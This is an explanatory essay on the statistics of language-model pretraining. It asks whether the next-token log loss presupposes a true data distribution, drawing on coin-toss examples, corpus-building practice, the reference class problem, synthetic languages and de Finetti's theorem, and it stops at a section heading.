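# Is there a true data distribution behind next-token prediction?

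## What does next-token training minimize?

A language model is a computer program that takes the opening of a document and outputs a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Chatbots write their replies by drawing from those probabilities one piece at a time. Developers build language models mostly by pretraining, in which they run a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers over trillions of words of existing text and change the numbers slightly to raise the probability of whatever actually came next.

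Papers on language models usually also call the training text a sample from a "data distribution", a probability distribution over all possible texts, and describe the trained model as an approximation to it. Nobody has observed that distribution. Developers have a long but finite list of documents that people collected, cleaned and put in some order. Whether the list comes from a real distribution that the model could approximate is an old kind of question in the foundations of statistics. The question also matters in practice, because researchers argue over whether a model is aligned with its training objective (the quantity that training should minimize), and many of them define that objective in terms of the distribution.

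### Tokens, the chain rule and log loss

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, builds the vocabulary by repeatedly merging common adjacent pairs. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates this with the string "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", so replacing it with a new symbol, "d", gives "dcddc". The most common pair is then "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede". On real text, the merging runs for many thousands of rounds. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens for a small open model whose training run anyone can replay. The tokenizer of *Motif 3* (2026), a much larger model, can merge across spaces, so it has single tokens for phrases such as "of the".

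A model that gives probabilities only for the next token still fixes a probability for every whole text, by the chain rule:

$$q(x_1, \dots, x_n) = q(x_1)\, q(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots q(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

Here $q$ is the model and $q(x_2 \mid x_1)$ is the probability it gives to the second token once the first is known. If the model gives the tokens of a three-token text probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn, the whole text has probability 1/64.

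The chain rule holds for every distribution over sequences, so using it assumes nothing about where text comes from. It makes predicting the next token and assigning high probability to whole documents the same statistical task. Cao and Vempala (2025) prove this in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* and add a caveat about the computation required. A program can easily write true sentences of the form "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ..." by picking the primes first and multiplying them, but a model working from left to right has to factor the number.

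Training scores the model by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have losses of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Logarithms turn the product in the chain rule into a sum, so the three-token text has a total loss of 6 bits, or an average of 2 bits per token. Pretraining minimizes this average, whose value depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. On a sample of English, the Motif 3 tokenizer averages 5.68 bytes per token and the Qwen3.5 tokenizer averages 4.51, so two equally good models could have quite different losses per token. Researchers who compare models with different tokenizers therefore often divide the total loss by the number of bytes instead.

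### Ten reports of a coin toss

A very small corpus shows most of what is at issue. It holds ten reports of coin tosses, seven saying "heads" and three saying "tails", and the only token to predict is that last word. A predictor that always gives "heads" a probability of 0.7 loses 0.515 bits on each heads report and 1.737 bits on each tails report, for an average of 0.881 bits. A predictor that always answers 0.5 loses exactly 1 bit every time. No constant answer does better on these ten reports than 0.7, which is the empirical distribution: the relative frequencies in the actual finite training text. (A predictor that had memorized the order of the ten reports could bring its loss to zero, a possibility that matters below.)

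### A sum that computers calculate, and an expectation that theorists assume

For a corpus of $N$ tokens, the average log loss is

$$\hat{L}(q) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens that come before $x_i$ in the same stretch of text. This is what the software computes. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) matches the formula line by line to nanoGPT, a compact open-source training program. The program takes the model's predictions and the same token sequence shifted along by one place, and calculates the loss of the one against the other. The only probabilities anywhere in that calculation are the model's own.

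Theoretical papers tend to start from a second formula. For documents of $n$ tokens, and with the token losses added up by the chain rule, Cao and Vempala's objective comes to

$$L(q) = -\frac{1}{n}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[ \log q(x_1, \dots, x_n) \big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}$ means "average over texts $x$ drawn from $p$", where $p$ is described as "the distribution that generates the training documents". *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) also treats pretraining as estimating an unknown source distribution from samples.

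Baptista and colleagues give both formulas and explain how they are related. They assume that the training sequences are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. Under that assumption, the finite sum estimates the expectation, so minimizing the sum is a reasonable way to try to minimize the expectation. They concede that the assumption fails in practice, because developers filter and rebalance the data in ways that depend on the whole dataset.

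The expectation sign alone doesn't show whether a loss is defined over a true distribution or a finite dataset. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) uses nearly the same notation for an average over the training dataset. Izzo can then write down the best possible predictor exactly. Its probability for a token after a given context is the number of times that token follows the context in the corpus, divided by the number of times the context appears. For the coin reports, this gives seven tenths.

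For real text, minimizing the finite sum gives a predictor nobody would deploy. Izzo notes that a string of even twenty tokens is unlikely to occur twice in a corpus unless it belongs to a longer duplicate passage, so the best predictor of the finite corpus mostly puts probability 1 on the one continuation recorded there. The dataset of Donaghy and colleagues holds 332.2 million documents with an average length of 1,356 tokens. A predictor that stored them all and gave each an equal probability would need at most about 28 bits to identify one, or 0.02 bits per token. Their trained model ended at 2.58 nats per token on held-out text, or about 3.7 bits. Judged by the finite sum alone, the lookup table is far better, but it gives probability zero to any document it has not stored. Writing the objective as an expectation expresses the wish that the model should also do well on text outside the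 corpus. Whether expressing that wish requires a true distribution is a separate question.

### Entropy plus divergence

The second formula has a property that explains much of its appeal. Take any text $x$ and write

$$-\log q(x) = -\log p(x) + \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

which is true because the two $\log p(x)$ terms cancel. Now average both sides over texts drawn from $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\log q(x)] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

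The term $H(p)$ is the entropy of $p$, the log loss that remains even when $q$ equals $p$. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using $q$ when the texts come from $p$. It equals minus the average of $\ln(q/p)$ under $p$. Since $\ln t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$, that average is at most zero, so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ and $p$ agree.

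Training can change $q$ but not $H(p)$, so every reduction in expected loss is a reduction in divergence, and the same model minimizes both. Cao and Vempala use this to compare two models. The difference between the models' per-token losses, multiplied by the document length, equals the difference between their divergences from $p$, so one can measure progress toward $p$ without knowing its entropy. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) splits the remaining divergence into a part due to imperfect optimization and a part that no model of the given type could remove.

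A true distribution is a probability distribution that exists independently of any observer and from which the training text was drawn. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states the same identity as a proposition beginning "Given a true distribution P". But the identity holds for any probability distribution $p$, including the frequencies in ten coin reports, where the loss of the 0.5 predictor splits into 0.881 bits of entropy and 0.119 bits of divergence. Saying that the corpus came from a true distribution is therefore a further claim about the world, which the derivation doesn't establish.

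### Why the choice of data matters

Suppose someone took the ten coin reports from a pool of 1,000, of which 620 read "heads". This pool is the population of text, a specified finite set of documents, seen and unseen, to which the predictor should generalize. Suppose also that the coin is fair. A fair coin would almost never give 620 heads in 1,000 tosses, so the people who wrote the reports must have favoured heads, perhaps by not writing down some of the tails. The table gives the average log loss in bits for three constant predictors.

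| Probability given to "heads" | Over the ten reports | Over the pool of 1,000 | Over tosses of the fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.979 | 1.126 |
| 0.62 | 0.902 | 0.958 | 1.043 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The 0.7 predictor is the best of the three on the ten reports, close to the best on the pool, and worse than an even guess about the coin, even though it behaves identically in all three columns. The claim that it "matches its training objective" is therefore true, roughly true or false depending on the column, and has no fixed meaning until someone specifies which data the average is taken over.

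Wagner and Abend use a coin to illustrate the different things people want from a model's probabilities. Reports of tosses depend on reporters' habits, so a model that has learned the reports perfectly can still be wrong about the coin. If a user only wants the most likely outcome and the coin favours heads, the model will be right most often by always saying "heads", which amounts to giving heads a probability of 1. Under log loss, the first report of tails would then make the loss infinite.

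Full-size training runs show the same dependence. Donaghy and colleagues logged their model's loss during training on both the current training batches and a fixed held-out set. Between 150 billion and 250 billion tokens, the smoothed training loss rose from 2.56 to 2.66 nats, while the held-out loss fell from 2.65 to 2.61. They attributed the rise to changes in the mix of documents within the batches.

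### How developers make a training corpus in 2026

Developers filter and reweight text before training, and each step changes which text the training loss is averaged over. The web text for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, began as 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language cut that to 38.8 billion, and removing exact copies, near copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original number. After such filtering, how often a page appears on the web is a poor guide to how often it appears in training. The developers of *K2-V2* (2025) restored some of the repetition by counting documents three to ten times, depending on how many duplicates they had found. They chose these weights by rule of thumb and small trials. Developers also remove text that overlaps with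 their tests, to keep the tests fair. The pipeline for *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) dropped 2.3 million documents that shared a run of thirteen tokens or words with a benchmark question.

Developers then mix the sources. The Olmo team trained many tiny models on different blends of web pages, code, mathematics and academic papers, fitted a formula that predicts test results from the blend, and picked the blend with the best prediction. They repeated code to raise it from 137 billion tokens in the pool to 409 billion in the final mix. The team calls the original proportions the "natural distribution", although those proportions result from the earlier filtering. The models in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) went through their entire first-stage dataset of 570 billion tokens four times. Motif 3's developers changed the blend during training, using a scheduler that moved the proportions toward mathematics,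 code and reasoning while the number of datasets grew from 19 to 57. They contrast this with "a single fixed sampling distribution".

A growing part of the text comes from other language models. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) calls synthetic data a standard component of training and offers 486 billion tokens of web text rephrased by a model. The corpus for *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) also includes problems and solutions with no human original, and *It's All Training* (2026) describes models that learned only from synthetic text. For synthetic text, at least, we can identify a program that drew it from known probabilities, though later filtering changes those probabilities too.

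Last, the software shuffles the documents. In the run of Donaghy and colleagues, one pseudorandom generator picked which source supplied the next document, and others fixed the order of documents within each source. All the random draws in that run were choices among documents already on disk. The software joined the chosen documents end to end, with a separator after each, and cut the result into windows of 4,096 tokens. Words kept their order within each document, but which documents ended up next to each other was arbitrary. The stream is "a pure function of the training seed", which was 42, so anyone with the dataset and that seed can regenerate every window in its original order.

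## Which distributions could the training loss be about?

A developer who calls a training corpus a sample from a "data distribution" could mean any of four things. The distribution might be the relative frequencies in the corpus itself. It might be the sampling procedure that filters, weights and shuffles a pool of documents. It might be a larger finite population of text that includes the corpus. Or it might be a random process that produced the text and could have produced other text instead.

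Each of these distributions has its own ideal predictor, the one with the lowest possible average log loss, and these predictors can differ. Suppose the pool of 1,000 coin reports comes from two websites. The larger site has 800 reports, of which 560 say "heads", and the smaller has 200, of which 60 do. A developer who doesn't want the larger site to dominate draws half of the training reports from each. Seven of the ten reports that end up in the corpus say "heads", as before.

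| Distribution | Who fixes it | Best constant probability for "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| The ten reports in the corpus | The developer, by finishing the dataset | 0.7 |
| The developer's sampler | The developer, by choosing equal weights | 0.5 |
| The pool of 1,000 reports | Whoever decides what the predictor should cover | 0.62 |
| A random process behind the reports | Nobody, if it is a fact of nature | Unknown |

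The sampler's answer matches a fair coin's only because of the weights the developer chose. The last row is about the process that writes the reports, so it isn't about the coin either. Because that process includes people who leave out some of the tails, its probability of "heads" would be above 0.5, if it has one at all.

### A perfect fit to the corpus

The empirical distribution certainly exists, since anyone with the files can calculate it. The trouble is its ideal predictor, and a proof in *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) makes the reason easy to see. List every distinct context $c$ in the corpus, where a context is all the text from the start of a document up to some point. Let $n_{c,v}$ be the number of times that token $v$ came next. For a corpus of $N$ tokens, the average log loss is then

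$$\hat{L}(q) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{c} \sum_{v} n_{c,v} \log q(v \mid c)$$

Each context has its own part of this sum, so one can minimize the parts separately. The result is the table of corpus frequencies that Izzo wrote down. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) reaches the same table by splitting the training loss into an entropy and a divergence, with corpus frequencies in place of $p$. *Lost in Backpropagation* begins its analysis by assuming that the dataset is a sample from a distribution $P$ over token sequences, but the proof does not use $P$.

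For a context that occurs once, the table gives the recorded token a probability of 1, and nearly all contexts longer than a few words occur only once. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 2.7 × 10²⁰ four-token strings. Most of them are nonsense, but as strings get longer, even the sensible ones soon outnumber the contexts in any corpus. *Lost in Backpropagation* reports that almost every context was unique in batches of up to a few million tokens of web text. The exceptions are mostly the first few words of documents. Thousands of documents may open with "The", so the ideal predictor spreads its probability over many tokens there. Once the opening words match only one document, the predictor reproduces the rest of that document.

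A language model's final layer can't represent every possible table of probabilities, but *Lost in Backpropagation* also proves that a model can match the probability of the most likely token in every context as closely as one likes, even if the network passes only two numbers to that layer. (The proof assumes that the rest of the network can assign those two numbers freely to each context.) That is all the memorizing predictor requires for contexts with one recorded continuation. So neither the loss nor the final layer keeps a model from memorizing, and something else has to, such as a limit on the number of passes over the data.

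*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a working program similar to the memorizing predictor, built on corpora of up to trillions of tokens. When a new context doesn't occur in the corpus, the program drops words from the front until the remainder does, then uses the counts of what follows that remainder. The paper calls an estimate "sparse" if only one token ever follows the matched text in the corpus. Sparse estimates predicted the next token better than the others did, presumably because they tend to come from longer matches. They also give every other token a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite when they are wrong, so *Infini-gram* blends its estimates with a neural model's. Shortening the context and blending in a neural model both rest on assumptions about text outside the corpus, which can't be derived from the corpus frequencies.

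### The developer's sampler

The sampling procedure exists too, as code. If it picks a source according to fixed weights and then a document at random within that source, each document's probability is the source's weight divided by the number of documents in it. A report on the smaller coin website has a probability of 1/400 per draw, and one on the larger site 1/1,600. This is the only step in making a corpus of human text where we know a random draw took place. So the phrase "the distribution from which we sampled the training data" literally refers to the sampling procedure's distribution.

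Strictly, the draws aren't random either, because the seed determines the whole stream. But treating them as random does little harm, since nobody chose the seed based on the documents' content.

The weights are a bigger problem. Developers choose them to get good test results, and some change them during a run, as Motif 3's developers did. There may therefore be no single distribution to match. More importantly, if the purpose of training were to match the sampler, every blend would be correct by definition. But developers run small experiments to find a better blend, so they think a blend can be wrong and must judge it by some other standard.

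The sampler's ideal predictor is also a lookup table, but it assigns documents different probabilities than the corpus table does. It may include documents in the pool that training never reached, but it still gives zero probability to everything outside the pool.

### A larger population and three borrowers

A developer could instead name a population, such as every English page that Common Crawl will archive in 2027. Nobody can calculate its frequencies yet, but they will have definite values. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) uses the example of a factory to distinguish such a population from a random process. The owner of a machine that makes bolts can ask how many of the 100 bolts in a box are defective, or how many defective bolts the machine makes on average. The owner can answer the first question by counting, without using probability. The second question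 makes sense only if a random process runs each time the machine makes a bolt.

Höltgen and Williamson (2026) argue in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* that there are no true distributions, and that even the frequencies in a large enough box don't qualify. Their first objection is that the frequencies depend on which population we choose. For example, to estimate the probability that an American with certain attributes will commit a crime within a year, we could use data from the whole country over ten years or over twenty. If few people share the attributes, the two frequencies may be far apart, and nothing in the data makes either of them the correct one.

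Höltgen and Williamson also measured this with models that predict income from US census data. One model in each pair learned from 2017 data and the other from 2014 to 2017 data, and both made predictions about people in the 2018 data. In the four largest states, well-tuned models in a pair were about equally accurate, but about 10% of their predictions differed by at least 10%. A defender of true distributions can reply that both models are imperfect estimates, or that the distribution changed over those years. The experiment shows that the choice of population matters even for good models, but it can't rule out a true distribution behind the populations.

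The second objection is harder to answer. Suppose that among millions of loan records only three describe people with a particular combination of very high income and otherwise favourable attributes, and that two of those three defaulted, a frequency of 2/3. A lender using a table of the population's frequencies would reject such applicants, even though people with higher incomes generally default less. One more record would move the figure to 1/2 or 3/4. Höltgen and Williamson conclude that we wouldn't want to learn this number even if we could. The lender wants a rule that works well on average for future applicants. The three past borrowers won't reappear as new cases, whereas the usual theory treats each case as a draw that could repeat.

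Text is a more extreme case than loans, because a long context usually matches one record instead of three. The ideal predictor for a finite population of text is therefore also a lookup table, including documents that nobody has seen. Nobody could learn that table from a sample, and a developer who had it couldn't use it to continue a new prompt.

So a population is useful for measuring a given predictor's average performance, but its frequencies are a poor target. Höltgen and Williamson use populations for measurement, and prove a theorem relating the error on a sample to the error on the whole population without assuming any distribution behind either.

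### Which contexts count as similar?

The loan example resembles the reference class problem, an old puzzle in the philosophy of probability. A single case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome can differ between them. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only ten paid for. Ten of those present were Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three were Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred, a Canadian former Boy Scout, was there. The probability that he didn't pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether the reference class is the whole crowd, the Scouts or the Canadians. The most specific class, Canadian Scouts, contains only Alfred, so it doesn't help.

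The probability that "guilty" comes after "The jury found the defendant" also depends on which texts one counts. They could be all English text, court reports, crime novels or one author's crime novels. Counting only cases that match everything earlier in the document leaves a class with one member. A language model takes the whole context as its input, so in a sense it always uses this narrowest class. But to predict anything new, it has to treat the context as similar to others. Which others depends on the network and how it learned, so the corpus alone doesn't determine them.

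The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that every informative theory of probability faces the problem, including theories that don't define probability by frequency. He splits it into a metaphysical part, about what the probability of an event is, and an epistemological part, about which probability should guide us. He thinks the metaphysical part goes away if we treat all probability as conditional. Alfred then has one probability of not paying given that he is a Scout and another given that he is Canadian, and there is no unconditional probability left to find. Hájek concedes that the epistemological part remains.

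Language models fit the first half of this well, since all their outputs are probabilities given a context. The second half is harder to reconcile with a true distribution of text. Such a distribution would assign correct probabilities in every context that could arise, including contexts that will occur only once, for which we can't learn the probabilities from frequencies.

Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about predictions for large groups. Suppose two models pass every statistical test so far but disagree about many people. Among the people to whom the first model gives much lower probabilities than the second, the models' average predictions might be 30% and 60%. Whatever share of this group has the outcome, at least one model's average is off by 15 percentage points or more, and its makers can correct it. Repeating this removes large disagreements about large numbers of people, but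 it doesn't settle the probability for any one person.

Höltgen and Williamson object that methods of this kind assume cases can be drawn repeatedly, with replacement, from a stable distribution, and that they can't guarantee better and better predictions for people with unique profiles who were not in the data. Applied to text, the method would find errors in how a model handles common kinds of context, such as openings of news stories. It would give much less information about the correct probability of the next token after one particular 5,000-word letter.

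### A random process behind "War and Peace"

The ideal predictor is more than a lookup table only if the distribution covers texts that nobody has written. A random process that generates text would cover them. Its ideal predictor would give each continuation the probability with which the process produces it, so it would also handle new text. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) explains that if the process were also stationary, meaning that its probabilities didn't depend on where in the sequence one starts, the lowest possible loss per token would approach a fixed value, the entropy rate. Many theoretical papers assume something like this process. Of the four distributions, it is the only one whose existence is in serious doubt.

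Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its modern axioms, asked what it could mean to use probabilities to measure the information in "War and Peace" (*Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, 1968; first published in Russian in 1965). Is it reasonable to include the book in a set of "possible novels" with a probability distribution over the set? Or should we treat its scenes as a random sequence in which the connections fade after a few pages? He had no objection to probabilities for a flow of congratulatory telegrams. An office handles many short, mostly unrelated messages, and in practice it can use their observed frequencies as probabilities.

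Vitányi, in *Tolstoy's Mathematics in "War and Peace"*, firmly answers no to the last question, because Tolstoy's idea that individuals can't change the course of history runs through the whole novel. Kolmogorov himself proposed doing without a distribution and measuring the information in an individual text by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

A web corpus partly resembles both of his examples. It consists of hundreds of millions of mostly short documents, many only loosely related, rather like the telegrams. The frequencies of common words and phrases in such a collection can be quite steady. But the documents are long enough that almost none recurs word for word, so frequencies don't help determine the probability of a whole document, which a distribution over texts has to supply.

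Höltgen and Williamson doubt that even coins have true probabilities. In their view, gambling devices seem to have them because the odds are stable, meaning that a roulette player can't easily learn anything that would improve on them. Quantum mechanics doesn't prove that true probabilities exist, since some versions of the theory are deterministic. Even if the world isn't deterministic, the quantum probability of heads could vary slightly around one half from toss to toss, depending on tiny differences in the conditions, whereas people who call a coin fair have a single probability in mind.

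Their practical advice is narrower than this. They accept that a data-generating distribution can be a useful idealization for gambling devices and pseudorandom number generators. They reject it, even as an idealization, for social settings in which people make predictions about people, such as predictions about crime, credit and income. Whether the advice covers language models is a matter of judgement. People write most text, and its subjects, spelling and style change from year to year. Extra information, such as the author and the date, also changes the odds of the next word a great deal and makes it easier to predict. In both respects text is much more like income than roulette. The automatic messages in a computer's log files may be closer to roulette.

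Their arguments against identifying the true distribution with a population also don't rule out identifying it with a random process, which isn't a count of anything. Their objection to the process is that nobody has given a good reason to believe in it. They quote the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who wrote that to suppose there is a probability measure over quantities of this sort "you need a lot of good arguments". This puts the burden of proof on those who believe in the process. The burden is heavy for text, because countless random processes could have produced any given corpus, and they differ in what else could have been written.

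### Languages with a known generator

Some training data come from a source we know completely, because researchers wrote it. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, used a source in which the probabilities for each token depend only on the token before it. We can calculate the entropy rate of such a source exactly, and no predictor can have a lower average loss on new sequences from it.

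Models that trained repeatedly on the same two million tokens reached a training loss far below the source's entropy rate. Their loss on held-out sequences fell at first and then rose. As it rose, the models were approaching the ideal predictor for their corpus but moving away from the ideal predictor for the source. With abundant data, held-out loss rose by at most 0.004 nats after its minimum. Training loss and held-out loss separate in the same way on human text, but nobody can plot the source's entropy rate for comparison.

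A known generator also lets researchers tell when a model is wrong about a sequence it has never seen. Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026) tested models on such sequences in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?* They chose an artificial language because, they write, natural languages have no ground-truth distribution to compare with. Their language consists of the whole numbers from zero to two million, written out in English words. They assigned the numbers probabilities using various formulas, drew a sample a tenth the size of the language, and trained a small model on it from scratch.

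The model learned uniform, steadily rising and bell-shaped distributions well. It also learned probabilities that rose and fell in a wave every ten numbers, since the last word of a number shows where it is in the wave. When the probability depended on whether a number was divisible by three, which no single word shows, the model failed and learned only a rough average. It also gave too much probability to short numbers such as "one" that often appear inside longer ones. All of these findings come from comparing the model with the formula, not with the sample, which contained no examples of most of the numbers.

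Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, went a step further and used a new generator for every training sequence. Each generator is a small random program: a few dozen connected variables update one another, with some noise, and the program turns the state of a few of them into a byte at each step. The researchers call each program a language, $\ell$, and draw it from a distribution $\pi$ that they designed. The best prediction for the next byte $x_i$ is then

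$$q^*(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \int w(\ell)\, \ell(x_i \mid x_{<i})\, d\ell$$

Here $\ell(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of the byte under the language $\ell$, and the weight $w(\ell)$ is the probability that $\ell$ is the generating language, given the bytes so far. The weights start from $\pi$ and shift toward languages that would have made those bytes likely. The ideal predictor is a weighted average over all the possible languages, and it usually matches none of them until nearly all the weight is on one.

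The model trained on 150 billion bytes of this material and no human text. With its weights frozen, it then predicted Wikipedia articles in six languages. Its loss started at 8 bits per byte, the loss of a uniform guess, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language, after a million bytes of context.

People, not random programs drawn from $\pi$, wrote Wikipedia. A model can therefore predict text well while approximating the ideal predictor for a distribution that played no part in producing that text. This weakens the argument that language models predict text so well that they must have found a true distribution of language.

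### A distribution that theorists assume openly

Other researchers assume a distribution without claiming to have found it. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, wanted to know whether a model that predicts well is bound to generate falsehoods. They use the same two levels as the experiment with random programs, but on paper. At the upper level, a "world distribution" $D_{\text{world}}$ selects a language distribution $D_L$, which gives a probability to every possible document. At the lower level, $n$ training documents come independently from the selected $D_L$. The probability of the whole training set is

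$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_L(x_1)\, D_L(x_2) \cdots D_L(x_n)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the language distributions that $D_{\text{world}}$ might select.

Suppose the world has one of two languages, with equal probability. In one, 70% of coin reports are "heads", and in the other, 50% are. Reports are independent within each language. The probability that one report is "heads" is 0.6, and the probability that two are is the average of 0.49 and 0.25, or 0.37. This is slightly more than the 0.36 we would get if the reports were independent overall. They aren't, because a report of heads is some evidence for the 70% language. After one such report, the probability of another is 0.37/0.6, or about 0.617.

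The upper level represents ignorance. Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts that no rule could predict, such as who had which sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If $D_L$ were fixed in advance, some algorithm could ignore the training data, output $D_L$ and never hallucinate. Because $D_L$ is drawn at random, no algorithm can determine which of the unseen lunches took place.

They prove that a model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, minus a term for miscalibration. The proof makes further assumptions, among them that plausible false statements far outnumber true ones. A model is calibrated in their sense if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that probability in the language distribution. If half of all posts about lunch report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model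 would make up about half of the lunches it describes.

Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their model requires an unchanging world, and that real training data contain duplicates and are not i.i.d. They defend these simplifications on the grounds that they are proving a lower bound. If a language model must hallucinate even with flawless data in an unchanging world, it will probably hallucinate under harder conditions too. That seems right in general, and one can accept it without believing that $D_L$ exists.

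The formula is less robust than the general point. If someone duplicated every document in the corpus, no fact would appear exactly once and the estimate would fall to zero, although the corpus would lack just as many facts as before. Applying the result to a real corpus therefore depends on how closely the corpus resembles independent draws. The expression for the probability of the whole training set can also describe someone's beliefs about documents whose order doesn't matter to them, without assuming a real $D_L$. De Finetti's theorem explains why such beliefs take this form.

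## What does de Finetti's theorem prove about hidden distributions?

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that beliefs with a certain symmetry always have the two-level form that Kalai and Vempala assumed. People with such beliefs reason as if each item were drawn separately from a hidden distribution, but they were unsure which one. The symmetry concerns only things people can observe, such as reports of coin tosses. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but philosophers dispute the conclusion de Finetti drew from it, that hidden distributions exist only in our beliefs.

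### Beliefs that ignore order

A joint probability is exchangeable if it stays the same when the items are reordered. For coin tosses, this means the probability of a sequence depends only on how many heads and tails it contains.

A rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1774 has this property. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, Laplace's rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}$$

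Before any tosses, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. By the chain rule, the probability of HHT is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and that of HTH is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. Both products have the denominators 2, 3 and 4. The numerators are 1 and 2 for the heads and 1 for the tail, in different orders. The same argument works for longer sequences, so Laplace's rule is exchangeable.

THH also has a probability of 1/12, so the probability of exactly two heads in three tosses is 1/4. No heads, one head and three heads each have a probability of 1/4 too. The philosopher Brian Skyrms explains in *Grades of Inductive Skepticism* (2014) that this pattern goes back to Thomas Bayes. Bayes assumed that an unknown chance was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and showed that every possible number of successes in $n$ trials then has the same probability, $1/(n+1)$. He thought this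 was a reasonable way to describe ignorance.

Independent tosses with a fixed probability of heads are exchangeable, but tosses can also be exchangeable without being independent. Under Laplace's rule, for example, a head on the first toss raises the probability of heads on the second from 1/2 to 2/3. Fortini and Petrone, in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, point out that someone who treated the tosses as independent could never learn from them, because earlier tosses would never change the prediction. The dependence means that we can learn something about the other tosses from each one, not that one toss physically affects the next.

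### An urn that keeps growing

De Finetti's theorem applies to sequences that could go on forever. If someone's beliefs about such a sequence of heads and tails are exchangeable, there is exactly one mixing measure $\mu$ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every $n$,

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^{h} (1-\theta)^{n-h} \, d\mu(\theta)$$

where $h$ is the number of heads among the $n$ tosses. The expression inside the integral is the probability of the sequence if the tosses are i.i.d. and each lands heads with probability $\theta$. The integral averages this over all values of $\theta$, using $\mu$ as the weights, so we can read $\mu$ as a prior over a hidden probability of heads. For Laplace's rule, $\mu$ is uniform, and HHT gets $\int_0^1 \theta^2(1-\theta)\,d\theta = 1/3 - 1/4 = 1/12$, as before.

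*De Finetti's Gambit* (Schwarz, 2025) sketches a proof that shows where $\theta$ comes from. Suppose we toss a coin $N$ times, a fraction $R$ of the tosses are heads, and we want the probability that the first three are HHT. If we knew $R$, exchangeability would make every order of the $N$ tosses equally likely, so the first three would be like three balls drawn without replacement from an urn of $N$ balls, a fraction $R$ of them marked heads. With 60% heads, the probability of HHT is 0.167 for an urn of ten balls, 0.146 for a hundred and 0.1442 for a thousand. If we put each ball back after drawing it, the probability is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. The draws get closer to i.i.d. as $N$ grows because taking a few balls from a huge urn barely changes what is left.

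We don't know $R$, so we average over its possible values, weighting each by our probability for it. As $N$ grows without limit, our distribution for $R$ approaches $\mu$. The proof never assumes that the coin has an objective chance of landing heads. The number $\theta$ is the limit of the fraction of heads as the number of tosses grows, and $\mu$ describes our uncertainty about that limit.

In 1955 Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended the theorem to items of almost any kind. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, give the precise conditions and the general formula, which one can write as

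$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int Q(x_1)\, Q(x_2) \cdots Q(x_n) \, d\mu(Q)$$

Here $Q$ is a probability distribution over the possible items, and $\mu$ is a prior over such distributions. Hewitt and Savage's proof is geometric. The exchangeable probabilities form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also exchangeable. The i.i.d. probabilities are the corners of this set, and every other point is a weighted average of corners.

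If the items are documents, $Q$ assigns a probability to every possible document. The formula is then the one Kalai and Vempala used for a training set, with $Q$ in place of their language distribution and $\mu$ in place of their world distribution. The formula fails for some unusual spaces of items, but the space of finite token strings isn't one of them.

### The eleventh coin report

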